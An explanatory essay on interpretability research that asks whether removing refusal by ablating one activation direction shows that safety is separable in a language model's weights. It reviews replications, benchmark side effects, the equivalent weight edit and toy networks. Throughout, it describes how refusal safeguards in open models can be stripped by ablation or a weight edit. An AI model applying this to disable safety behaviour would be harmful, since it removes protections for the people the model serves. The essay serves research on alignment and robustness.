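# Does removing refusal with a single direction show that safety is separable in a model's weights?

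## Three meanings of "separable" in a language model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that erasing one direction from a chat model's internal activations largely stops it refusing harmful requests. The result held across 13 openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, and their scores on most tests of general ability barely changed. Does this mean that safety is located in its own part of a language model, separate from the model's other abilities?

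*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, treats the result as causal evidence for a modular refusal mechanism in the tested models, but leaves open how deeply safety is integrated with the rest of the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) treats it as a sign that safety shares its space with all the model's other behaviour and has no isolated circuit. These readings are more compatible than they seem, because an experimenter might well be able to remove refusal selectively from a shared space. The confusion comes from the word "separable", which people use for claims about activations, about weights and about functions. Distinguishing these claims requires some knowledge of how a language model is built.

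### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict each token from the ones before it. A transformer's weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same whatever text it processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text using those weights, so they vary with the text.

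For every token the model maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table of weights. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron") transforms the vector at each token position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

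x̃ = x + Attention(x at this position and earlier ones)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing, and the layers exchange information only through it. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying its own result by an output matrix and adding the product. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written, and what a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

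The stream's size and the number of matrices that write to it also matter for separability. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, so layers can pass many different messages without interference. In a model with 80 layers, the embedding, 80 attention parts and 80 MLPs all add to the same vector, so whatever it contains near the end may have come from weights almost anywhere in the network.

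### Directions, and how to remove one

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. The dot product of an activation and a direction, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, is a single number called the activation's component along that direction. Interpretability researchers care about directions because of the linear representation hypothesis. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) set it out in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, models represent concepts as directions, and the size of the component gives the intensity of the concept. A good deal of experimental evidence supports this for some concepts, but some models represent other concepts in other ways.

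One simple way to find a direction is to take the average activation on harmful requests, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the difference to length one. Researchers call the result a difference-in-means direction. If removing it reduces refusal and adding it induces refusal, they call it a refusal direction. The name refers only to this effect. Arditi and colleagues say their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation.

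To remove a direction r from an activation x, one subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and r were (0.6, 0.8). The activation (7, 1) has a component of 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 along r. Subtracting 5r = (3, 4) leaves (4, −3), whose component along r is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Removing this one direction changed both coordinates because r is not parallel to either axis.

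A second activation, (10, 5), has a component of 10 along r, so subtracting (6, 8) leaves (4, −3) again. The two activations differed only in how strongly they expressed r, and after the projection they are identical, so no later layer can process them differently. The projection preserves differences at right angles to r. For example, (7, 1) and (11, −2) both have a component of 5 along r, and they become (4, −3) and (8, −6), which are as far apart as the original activations.

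Removing one direction eliminates half the dimensions of a two-dimensional space but leaves 3,999 dimensions in a 4,000-dimensional residual stream. Directional ablation subtracts the component along that direction from every residual-stream activation, at every layer and token position, so later layers cannot restore it.

### Activations, weights and functions

*Activation-level separability* means that one can remove a behaviour by changing a small part of activation space while other behaviours stay intact. Directional ablation tests this directly, and it supports the claim if refusals fall while other abilities hold up on tests sensitive enough to detect a loss. The claim is false if no small change to activation space stops refusal, or if every small change that does also damages something else.

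Both parts of the test are matters of degree. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes a replication in which ablating one direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, a large but incomplete reduction. The refusal rate on benign requests was 0% before and after. Because it could not have fallen, it is weak evidence about what the ablation left intact.

*Parameter-level separability* means that a behaviour depends on identifiable weights that other behaviours do not need. To confirm it for refusal, researchers would have to disable a set of weights and show that refusal disappears while other abilities remain. It would be evidence against separability if other abilities also needed the weights that refusal depends on. A failure to find separable weights is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the researchers divided up the weights badly.

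That worry is serious because, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a network's parameters amount to one long vector with no obvious division into parts. They propose that the parts in a good division should add up to the original weights and that each should be as simple as possible. On any given input, the model should need only a few parts, and switching off any combination of the others should leave its output intact. This is a much stricter standard than finding weights whose removal hurts refusal. It is also hard to apply at scale, and their demonstration used a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to models of up to 8 billion parameters, though their main comparison covers one weight matrix in each of three models.

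Knowing the refusal direction is not enough to identify directly which weights produce refusal. Cao and colleagues note that finding a feature in the activations does not reveal which weights create, use or transform it. Sharkey and colleagues make the more general point that directions interact with a network's mechanisms but are not themselves those mechanisms. Removing the direction can therefore suppress refusal without showing where the model computes it or whether the same weights also serve other functions.

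*Functional separability* means that the model computes a behaviour with a process that no other ability uses. This is implausible for refusal as a whole, because a model has to understand a harmful request to refuse it for the right reason, and it needs the same understanding to answer. It is an open question whether judging the request harmful, deciding to refuse and wording the refusal each use general processes or specialised ones. To confirm that one of these steps is functionally separable, researchers would need to find the process that carries it out, show that this process is sufficient for the step, and show that other abilities work without it. Finding an intermediate computation that both refusal and some other ability require would be evidence against separability.

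Even with a clear definition, the answer can depend on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared grammatical tasks with tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts. For each task, the researchers found a circuit, the smallest part of the model that suffices to perform it. The grammar circuits overlapped little with circuits for the other tasks, which suggests separate mechanisms, but the grammar circuits also overlapped little with one another. When the researchers tested circuits on each other's tasks, however, the grammar circuits performed other grammatical tasks better than reasoning or factual recall. A study of refusal that used only one of these measures could easily have reached a different conclusion with the other.

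Experiments on small networks give two reasons not to treat separate weights as proof of separate functions. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) reports that typical networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but also tend not to reuse weights when the same function is needed twice. Two distinct sets of weights may therefore perform the same function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that the parts of a network specialised in different tasks only when the structural separation between them was extreme. Finding a set of weights that only refusal needs would therefore not establish what those weights compute.

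### Refusal and safety

Refusal is only one part of safety, so a result about refusal may not hold for safety as a whole. A safe chat model also recognises dangerous requests, warns about risks, leaves hazardous details out of otherwise helpful answers, and avoids deceiving users. Ablating a refusal direction might affect all of these behaviours or none of them, and counting refusals is not enough to tell which.

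Arditi and colleagues measured refusal and safety separately. Their refusal score records whether a response contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Their safety score records whether a second model, trained to detect harmful content, classifies the response as safe. The two scores can disagree, since a model that no longer refuses may produce something confused or harmless. But both scores concern responses to harmful requests, which are only a small part of what people mean by safety.

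Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, such as lacking the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that these refusals share a dominant direction with safety refusals. If that is right, a refusal direction may have as much to do with declining in general as with harm. Even if refusal is separable in every sense above, showing that safety is separable would still require testing the other safety behaviours one by one.

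### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have long inferred how the mind is organised from what people lose after brain injury. Researchers have also applied this method to language models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) damages models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and reports both discrete circuits and dense entanglement between functions.

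In a single dissociation, damage takes away one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, either ability can be lost while the other remains. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a classic example from reading. One patient could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test but only 47% of irregular words. Another read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Each patient alone shows a single dissociation, and together they show a double one. The natural explanation is that reading involves at least two processes and that each patient had damage to a different one.

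The term "double dissociation" goes back to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 was asking what damage to the temporal lobes reveals about vision. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) separates two questions in Teuber's discussion: whether a function depends only on a particular region (localisation), and whether that region serves only that function (dedication). A region could meet either condition without meeting the other, and so could a direction or a set of weights. Teuber wanted double dissociations because when damage impairs one ability and spares another, the impaired ability may just be the more fragile of the two.

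The 2024 finding has the form of a single dissociation, in which a model loses refusal but keeps its general ability. A double dissociation would also require a change that removes some other ability and leaves refusal in place. Arditi and colleagues also added the direction, which made models refuse harmless requests, but this doesn't meet that requirement because adding and removing the direction increase and decrease the same behaviour. A model that could no longer do arithmetic but still refused harmful requests would complete a double dissociation between refusal and arithmetic, but it wouldn't help decide whether refusing is separate from recognising harm.

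## The experiment that removed refusal with one direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Activations vary from layer to layer, so this produced many candidate directions per model. They kept one that controlled refusal and whose removal barely changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions. The second requirement affects how much we can conclude from the small side effects they later reported.

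They then ran two tests on instructions they had not used to find the direction. In the first, the models answered 100 harmful instructions from ten categories, such as fraud, harassment and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but the models with the direction ablated refused few. In Llama-3 8B, for example, the share of responses containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a second model classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

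In the second test, the researchers added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, and its response described such information as illegal and unethical.

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports a control that tests whether removing any direction would stop refusals. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. In Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model compared, random ablation raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) from 22% to 45%, while ablating the difference-in-means direction raised it to 80%. Very small models may lose some refusals to almost any damage, but in larger ones the effect depends on which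 direction the experimenter removes.

### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. These claims are about the effects of interventions. Removing the direction largely stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse when it otherwise would not. An ignition key is necessary and sufficient for starting a car in much the same sense, although the car also needs an engine. Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list verbs, but the rest of the network still had to produce a grammatical refusal that mentioned verbs.

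After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one. The intervention therefore seems to change whether the model refuses without affecting its ability to phrase a refusal.

Both claims also depend on the test conditions. Developers often put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a conversation. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. With the default prompt, the rate also dropped from 61.0% to 6.9% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 62.9% to 4.4% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Qwen models' rates were nearly the same in both conditions.

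Llama-2's default prompt spells out safety rules and Qwen's does not, but this difference seems to explain little of the gap in attack success between the ablated models. When the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the ablated Qwen 7B, its attack success rate only fell from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 different prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The researchers tentatively conclude that Llama-2 models respond more strongly to system-level instructions of any kind.

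If that is right, some of the refusals that remained after ablation came from the model's ability to follow instructions, which serves many purposes besides safety. In Llama-2, the direction was necessary for refusing by default but much less so for refusing under explicit instructions.

In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, refusal can also persist through that text. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original chain of thought, and 70% when they deleted it. The model reads its chain of thought as it continues writing, and changing later activations does not change what it has already written, so an earlier decision to refuse can still affect the answer.

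### How far the result carries over to other models

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, reproduced the 2024 result only in part. They tested five other models. Ablating the direction lowered refusal in Command-R 7B and, more weakly, in Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1 70B, but raised it in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding the direction made Qwen3 and Llama refuse benign requests, had no effect in Mistral or Gemma, and turned half of Command-R's outputs into degenerate text.

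The most likely explanation for this apparently serious failure to replicate is that the models do have a refusal direction, but Gupta and colleagues missed it because they chose directions by a simpler criterion than the original one. Only their direction for Command-R passed the original check for side effects on harmless prompts. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, stayed closer to the original method and found that ablation substantially raised the attack success rate of both Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B, the two models in which Gupta and colleagues saw refusal increase.

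Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof. They say that their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best one, and warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. An existence proof is enough for activation-level separability, which requires only that *some* small change to activation space removes refusal and leaves other behaviour intact. A badly chosen direction that fails to do this is not evidence against separability.

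The harder part is "leaves other behaviour intact".

### Scores on tests of general ability

To look for side effects, the researchers ran each model and its ablated version on standard benchmarks. For these tests, they made the ablation permanent by editing the weights, which has the same effect as changing the activations. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has school math word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The table gives scores before and after ablation for the largest model in each family and for Qwen 7B, which had the largest single loss.

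| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
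| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Eleven of the 13 models stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of their original scores on every test except TruthfulQA. The other two were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

Ablation appears to have slightly weakened the other 11 models too. Of the 39 scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K across all 13 models, 28 fell, 10 rose and one did not change. If ablation had no effect on these abilities, rises and falls should be about equally common. The average loss was under one point on each test, but the split looks too uneven to be pure noise, even allowing for scores from the same model not being independent.

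Arditi and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, using loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. On ordinary web text, ablation raised Llama-3 8B's loss from 2.348 to 2.362. On text that the unmodified model had written, loss rose from 0.195 to 0.213, and all 13 models showed an increase on their own text. Some increase is expected, because almost any change to a model will make it slightly worse at predicting what it would have written before the change.

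The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed amount of the direction from every activation, whereas ablation removes whatever amount is present. Both methods used the same direction and reduced Llama-3 8B's refusals to 1%, but subtraction raised the model's loss on its own text to 0.441, an increase more than ten times as large as ablation's. They attribute this to subtraction pushing harmless activations, which contain little of the direction to begin with, into a range the model never normally produces. Side effects therefore depend on how a direction is removed as well as on what it represents, so a side effect alone does not prove that refusal and some other ability share a mechanism.

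### The fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is the only benchmark on which every model did worse. The losses ranged from 1.0 point in Llama-2 70B to 5.9 in Yi 6B and averaged a little over 3. If each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 scores would fall about once in 8,000 tries.

Arditi and colleagues point out that question categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, saying there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The ablated version called it "the eternal question" and listed reasons why a government might hide the truth.

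This may be a flaw in the benchmark. Some of its questions call for something like a refusal, so a model that refuses less will score lower even if it hasn't lost any other ability.

That reading still leaves a problem for separability, because the unmodified model answered the UFO question rather than refusing it, and corrected a false assumption in its answer. Correcting false assumptions is useful well beyond harmful requests, and ablation seems to have weakened it. Arditi and colleagues also note that fine-tuning models to stop refusing lowers their TruthfulQA scores. Refusing requests and correcting users' false assumptions may therefore be linked in these models, whichever method is used to remove refusal.

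This would be less surprising if the direction represented something broader than refusal, and the researchers acknowledge that its meaning is unclear. They looked for it in four base models, which have not yet been trained as chat models and do not refuse anything. The direction was already there, expressed strongly on harmful prompts and weakly on harmless ones. On this evidence, training connected an existing representation to refusal.

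*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found otherwise in OLMo-3 7B. Directions extracted separately from the base and chat versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, compared with 1 for identical directions and about 0.01 for unrelated ones. The two studies measured different things in different models, so both may be correct. If the first pattern is more common, ablation deletes part of a model's general representation of harmful text, and the name "refusal direction" is misleadingly narrow.

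### What unchanged scores can and cannot exclude

The benchmark results show that refusal is not so bound up with everything else that stopping it wrecks the model, which still solves 90.8% of its mathematics problems. They do not rule out smaller or more specialised losses.

Part of the problem is that GSM8K has only about 1,300 test questions. For a model that scores around 75%, the 99% confidence interval extends about three points on either side, so a real loss of two points could easily go unnoticed in any one model.

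The content of the tests matters more, because harmless text expresses the refusal direction only weakly. Ablation therefore removes little while a model works through a question about chemistry or grammar. Good scores show that the model can do without the direction on such questions, but they are little evidence of how it would perform on tasks that involve reasoning about harm without refusing, such as moderating a forum or explaining why a scam works. The researchers also ran the benchmarks without the formatting that marks a conversation, as a public leaderboard did at the time, so they tested the models outside the setting in which refusal normally occurs.

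The researchers had already rejected candidate directions that disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, so the small side effects on harmless benchmarks are partly a result of how they chose the direction. The experiment still shows that a direction with small side effects exists, but it doesn't show how entangled refusal usually is with other abilities. Arditi and colleagues say that every measure of coherence they used is flawed in some way, which is why they used several.

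Another possibility is that removing almost any direction would leave MMLU scores largely unchanged, since a residual stream has thousands of dimensions and losing one at random might do no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by comparing refusal-direction ablation with random-direction ablation in six models.

| Model | MMLU, unmodified | Change after removing refusal direction | Change after removing random direction |
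|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

In five of the six models, neither kind of ablation moved the score by more than 0.7 points. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 74.7 to 72.6, while random ablation left it at 74.8. This drop is weak evidence of a real loss, because the test used 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly three points on each score, and one apparent loss among six models is not surprising. The researchers also cut answers off after four tokens, so the models had no room to reason.

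The control supports the 2024 result in one respect, since removing the refusal direction reduced these models' performance about as little as removing an arbitrary one. But it also makes an unchanged MMLU score much less impressive, because a score that random ablation doesn't change either is unlikely to show what a single direction does.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a large change in behaviour that MMLU can miss. They mainly studied whether models recognise that someone else supplied the opening words of an answer. They asked each model whether it had meant what it said. Llama-3.1-8B answered yes 27.6 percentage points more often for answers it had written freely than for answers with a supplied opening. Ablating random directions shrank this gap to 10.9 points on average, while the MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of its original value.

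The other example is Gemma-3-12B, for which the researchers found no clean refusal direction. They measured how far ablation shifted the model's next-word probabilities on harmless prompts, where zero means no change. All 13 of the original directions scored below 0.1, but the best candidate for Gemma-3-12B scored 1.806. The researchers concluded that ablating it removed a substantial part of the model's benign behaviour along with refusal. The model's MMLU score barely changed after ablation, going from 71.2 to 71.3.

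### Moral judgement

A better test would use an ability that is plausibly related to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson chose moral judgement and measured it with 48 scenarios in which a model had to pick one of two verdicts, using random ablations of matching size as a control.

In OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, ablation eliminated refusal on the test set. Accuracy on moral judgement stayed within the range of the random control, going from 75% to 79% in OLMo-3 and from 87.5% to 81.2% in Qwen2.5. This dissociation is more convincing than one between refusal and school mathematics would be, because refusal and moral judgement are closely related abilities.

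Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently. Its accuracy on moral judgement fell from 75% to 60.4%, compared with 74.7% under random ablation, and its refusal rate fell only from 90% to 47.5%. At half strength, ablation had already lowered accuracy by about 8 points while the refusal rate was still 90%. In this model, the intervention damaged moral judgement before it reduced refusal, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a direction specific to refusing.

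The sample is small, and the full drop is seven scenarios. A different direction in the same model might separate the two abilities better. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models whose MMLU score did not fall when Nguyen and colleagues ablated its refusal direction. They extracted their direction separately, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can pass the usual capability check and still lose an ability closely related to safety.

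### Longer reasoning

MMLU and ARC questions require only one short answer each, and GSM8K problems take only a few steps. An ablation that slightly disturbs every token might do little damage over a sentence but much more over several thousand words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) examined four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Arditi also led the original study.

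Ablation made all four models comply with more harmful requests, though less reliably than it had in ordinary chat models. It also reduced their general capabilities more than it had in chat models. The researchers tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles (BBEH Mini). Scores fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5–30% of the original score. The researchers conclude that a single direction does not separate refusal from general capabilities as cleanly in reasoning models as it does in chat models.

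Other explanations are also possible. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a few mistakes make a large relative difference. The researchers report no random-direction control for these benchmarks. Without one, it is unclear whether the models lost something tied to refusal or whether long reasoning is more sensitive to any interference. They also screened their directions for side effects on harmless prompts less strictly than the 2024 study did, so some of the extra damage may come from the choice of direction.

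Ablating the refusal direction certainly interfered with long texts in one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model normally failed to finish 2.4% of its chains of thought on a set of harmful requests. After ablation with one version of the direction, it failed to finish 39.9%, sometimes because it fell into endless loops or produced gibberish. A second version raised the figure only to 4.1%, so most of this damage was avoidable.

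Reblitz-Richardson studied the same model and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Two of the three directions tested reversed at most 4% of refusals, and the third stopped refusals mainly by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues did obtain coherent compliance from GPT-OSS-20B, so the two results conflict on whether one direction is enough. The studies used different requests and different rules for what counts as coherent, and either difference could explain the conflict. In both studies, removing at least one direction stopped refusals but badly damaged the model's ability to write sensible text, which counting refusals alone would not have shown.

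## What the equivalent weight edit does and does not show

For their benchmark tests, Arditi and colleagues edited the models' weights once and did not intervene on the activations. The edited models rarely refuse, yet their general ability is largely intact. One could argue that the edit must therefore have removed something from the weights that refusal needs and other abilities do not. That would be close to the definition of parameter-level separability.

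An edit with these effects exists, but the argument draws the wrong conclusion about what the edit removes, and some algebra shows why.

### From activations to weights

Let h be a layer's internal result and W its output matrix, so that the layer adds Wh to the residual stream. If rᵀ stands for r laid out as a row, the dot product r · x is rᵀx, and the formula for directional ablation becomes

x′ = x − r rᵀx

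Suppose that the stream x has already lost its component along r, so that rᵀx = 0, and a layer now adds Wh. Ablating the sum gives

(x + Wh) − r rᵀ(x + Wh) = x + Wh − r rᵀWh = x + (W − r rᵀW)h

The result is the same as if nobody had touched the activations and the layer had used a different output matrix:

W′ = W − r rᵀW

The stream begins as a token's embedding, so making the same replacement in the embedding table removes r at the start. The first layer then receives the same vector under either intervention, computes the same h and passes the same vector to the next layer. The same holds for every later layer, so the two interventions produce identical outputs on every input.

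The direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example can be used to check that editing the weights gives the same result as editing the layer's output. Let W have the columns (7, 1) and (11, −2), and let h be (2, 1). The layer writes 2 × (7, 1) + 1 × (11, −2) = (25, 0), whose component along r is 15. Subtracting 15r = (9, 12) leaves (16, −12). The weight edit instead subtracts (3, 4) from each column, as in that example, which gives (4, −3) and (8, −6). The edited layer then writes 2 × (4, −3) + 1 × (8, −6) = (16, −12), the same output.

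### What follows from the equivalence

A simple change to the weights can therefore remove most refusals, at least in the models researchers have tested. This is a discovery, because nobody could have known in advance that subtracting one pattern from each writing matrix would be enough, or that the models would still work afterwards.

Whether a simple edit can remove refusal may also depend on how developers train their models. *INSEP* (2026) describes earlier defences that train a model to keep refusing after someone removes one estimated direction, and proposes one that makes harmful and harmless activations harder to tell apart along the difference-in-means direction. To the extent that such training works, the existence of a simple edit that removes refusal is a fact about particular models rather than about refusal in general.

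The equivalence, however, is not evidence that refusal has its own weights, because the derivation uses no facts about refusal. It holds for any direction, including a random one, in any network that adds up its layers' outputs in this way, even if every weight contributes to every behaviour. We learn about refusal only from how the edited model behaves, and we would have learned the same from ablating the activations.

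The exact equivalence also does not guarantee that the edit removes only refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) studied political censorship in four models and found that ablating a direction for politically sensitive topics stopped them from refusing to discuss those topics. Three models then answered accurately, but the fourth, Qwen3-8B, named the wrong events, apparently because the direction also carried knowledge of the topics. Ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B did not cause this error. The equivalence holds in all of these cases, so it cannot explain why some ablations have more side effects than others.

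The list of weights that the edit changes is not informative either, because it includes nearly every weight that writes to the residual stream. The edit applies to the embedding table and to the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer. It changes nearly every entry in these matrices because a typical direction has a non-zero value in nearly every coordinate.

Changing different weights could produce the same effect. Instead of preventing the layers from writing along r, an experimenter could prevent them from reading along r by changing only the matrices that read from the stream. In the simplified transformer described earlier, the two edits would produce identical outputs, although they would have no weights in common. (Real transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so there the match would be approximate.) If refusal were located in whichever weights an effective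 edit changes, it would be in two separate sets of weights.

A better defense of the parameter-level reading is that the refusal part of the weights may be the pattern that the edit subtracts, r rᵀW, summed over all the matrices, rather than the set of changed entries. That pattern is identifiable, and refusal depends on it, while benchmark results suggest that most other abilities do not.

This is true but much weaker than it sounds, because every direction has such a pattern. The pattern contains only the connections through which a layer's internal units move the residual stream along that direction. Showing that other abilities don't need those connections is therefore the same as showing that they don't need the direction, which is activation-level separability. The interesting part of the parameter-level claim is whether the units that feed those connections also contribute to other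 abilities, which is a separate question.

### Two networks that ablation cannot tell apart

Two very small networks illustrate the difference. Each has two inputs, x1 and x2. The first signals that a request is harmful, and the second represents the request's general content. Each network outputs a refusal signal r = x1, which is a single number giving the amount of output along the refusal direction, and a content signal c = x2. Between the inputs and outputs, each network has two internal units, u1 and u2.

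Network A mixes the inputs and then unmixes them:

u1 = x1 + x2, u2 = x2 − x1

r = (u1 − u2)/2, c = (u1 + u2)/2

Network B gives each output its own unit:

u1 = x1, u2 = x2

r = u1, c = u2

Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. In network A, u1 is 4 and u2 is 2, so r = (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and c = (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Network B gives the same outputs directly. The table shows the effects of ablating the refusal direction, which sets r to zero, and of deleting one unit.

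| Intervention | Network A (shared units) | Network B (separate units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | r = 1, c = 3 | r = 1, c = 3 |
| Ablate the refusal direction | r = 0, c = 3 | r = 0, c = 3 |
| Delete u1 | r = −1, c = 1 | r = 0, c = 3 |
| Delete u2 | r = 2, c = 2 | r = 1, c = 0 |

Ablation gives the same result in both networks for any input, so ablation experiments can't tell them apart, but deleting individual units can. In network B, deleting u1 removes the refusal signal and leaves the content intact, while deleting u2 does the reverse, which is a double dissociation. In network A, deleting either unit disrupts both outputs.

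The weight edit doesn't distinguish the two networks either. In network B it cuts the connection from u1 to r, and in network A it cuts the connections from both units to r. Those connections are used only for refusal in either network, but in network A the units behind them also produce the content signal. An ablation can therefore have no side effects even when refusal and content share every unit.

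One could fairly object that network A is just network B badly divided up. The combination (u1 − u2)/2 recovers x1, so an experimenter who counted combinations of units as parts would find a separate refusal part in network A too. But in a transformer's MLP, each unit applies a non-linear function to its value before passing it on, so regrouping the units generally won't produce such tidy parts. Ablation cannot show whether a better division of a real model's weights exists, though one might, and Bushnaq and colleagues are trying to find it.

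The weight edit is also consistent with the opposite conclusion, the reading in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that safety has no isolated circuit, but does not establish it. Network B has an isolated unit for refusal, which writes its result to one direction of the output, and the network responds to ablation in exactly the same way.

### What editing facts shows about location

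Toy networks show that an effective edit could mislead researchers about where a model does something, and research on factual knowledge shows that this happens in practice.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each of 652 simple facts that the model could complete correctly, such as which country a university is in, they asked where in the model the fact is stored and where an experimenter can most easily change it.

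To answer the first question, they used causal tracing. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name so that the model no longer produces the right answer. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that bring back a lot of it presumably carry the fact.

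For the second question they mainly used ROME, which edits the weights of one MLP layer to replace a true fact with a false one. They applied it separately at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

Edit success was almost unrelated to where causal tracing located a fact, though the two should have agreed if editing worked best where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that causal tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

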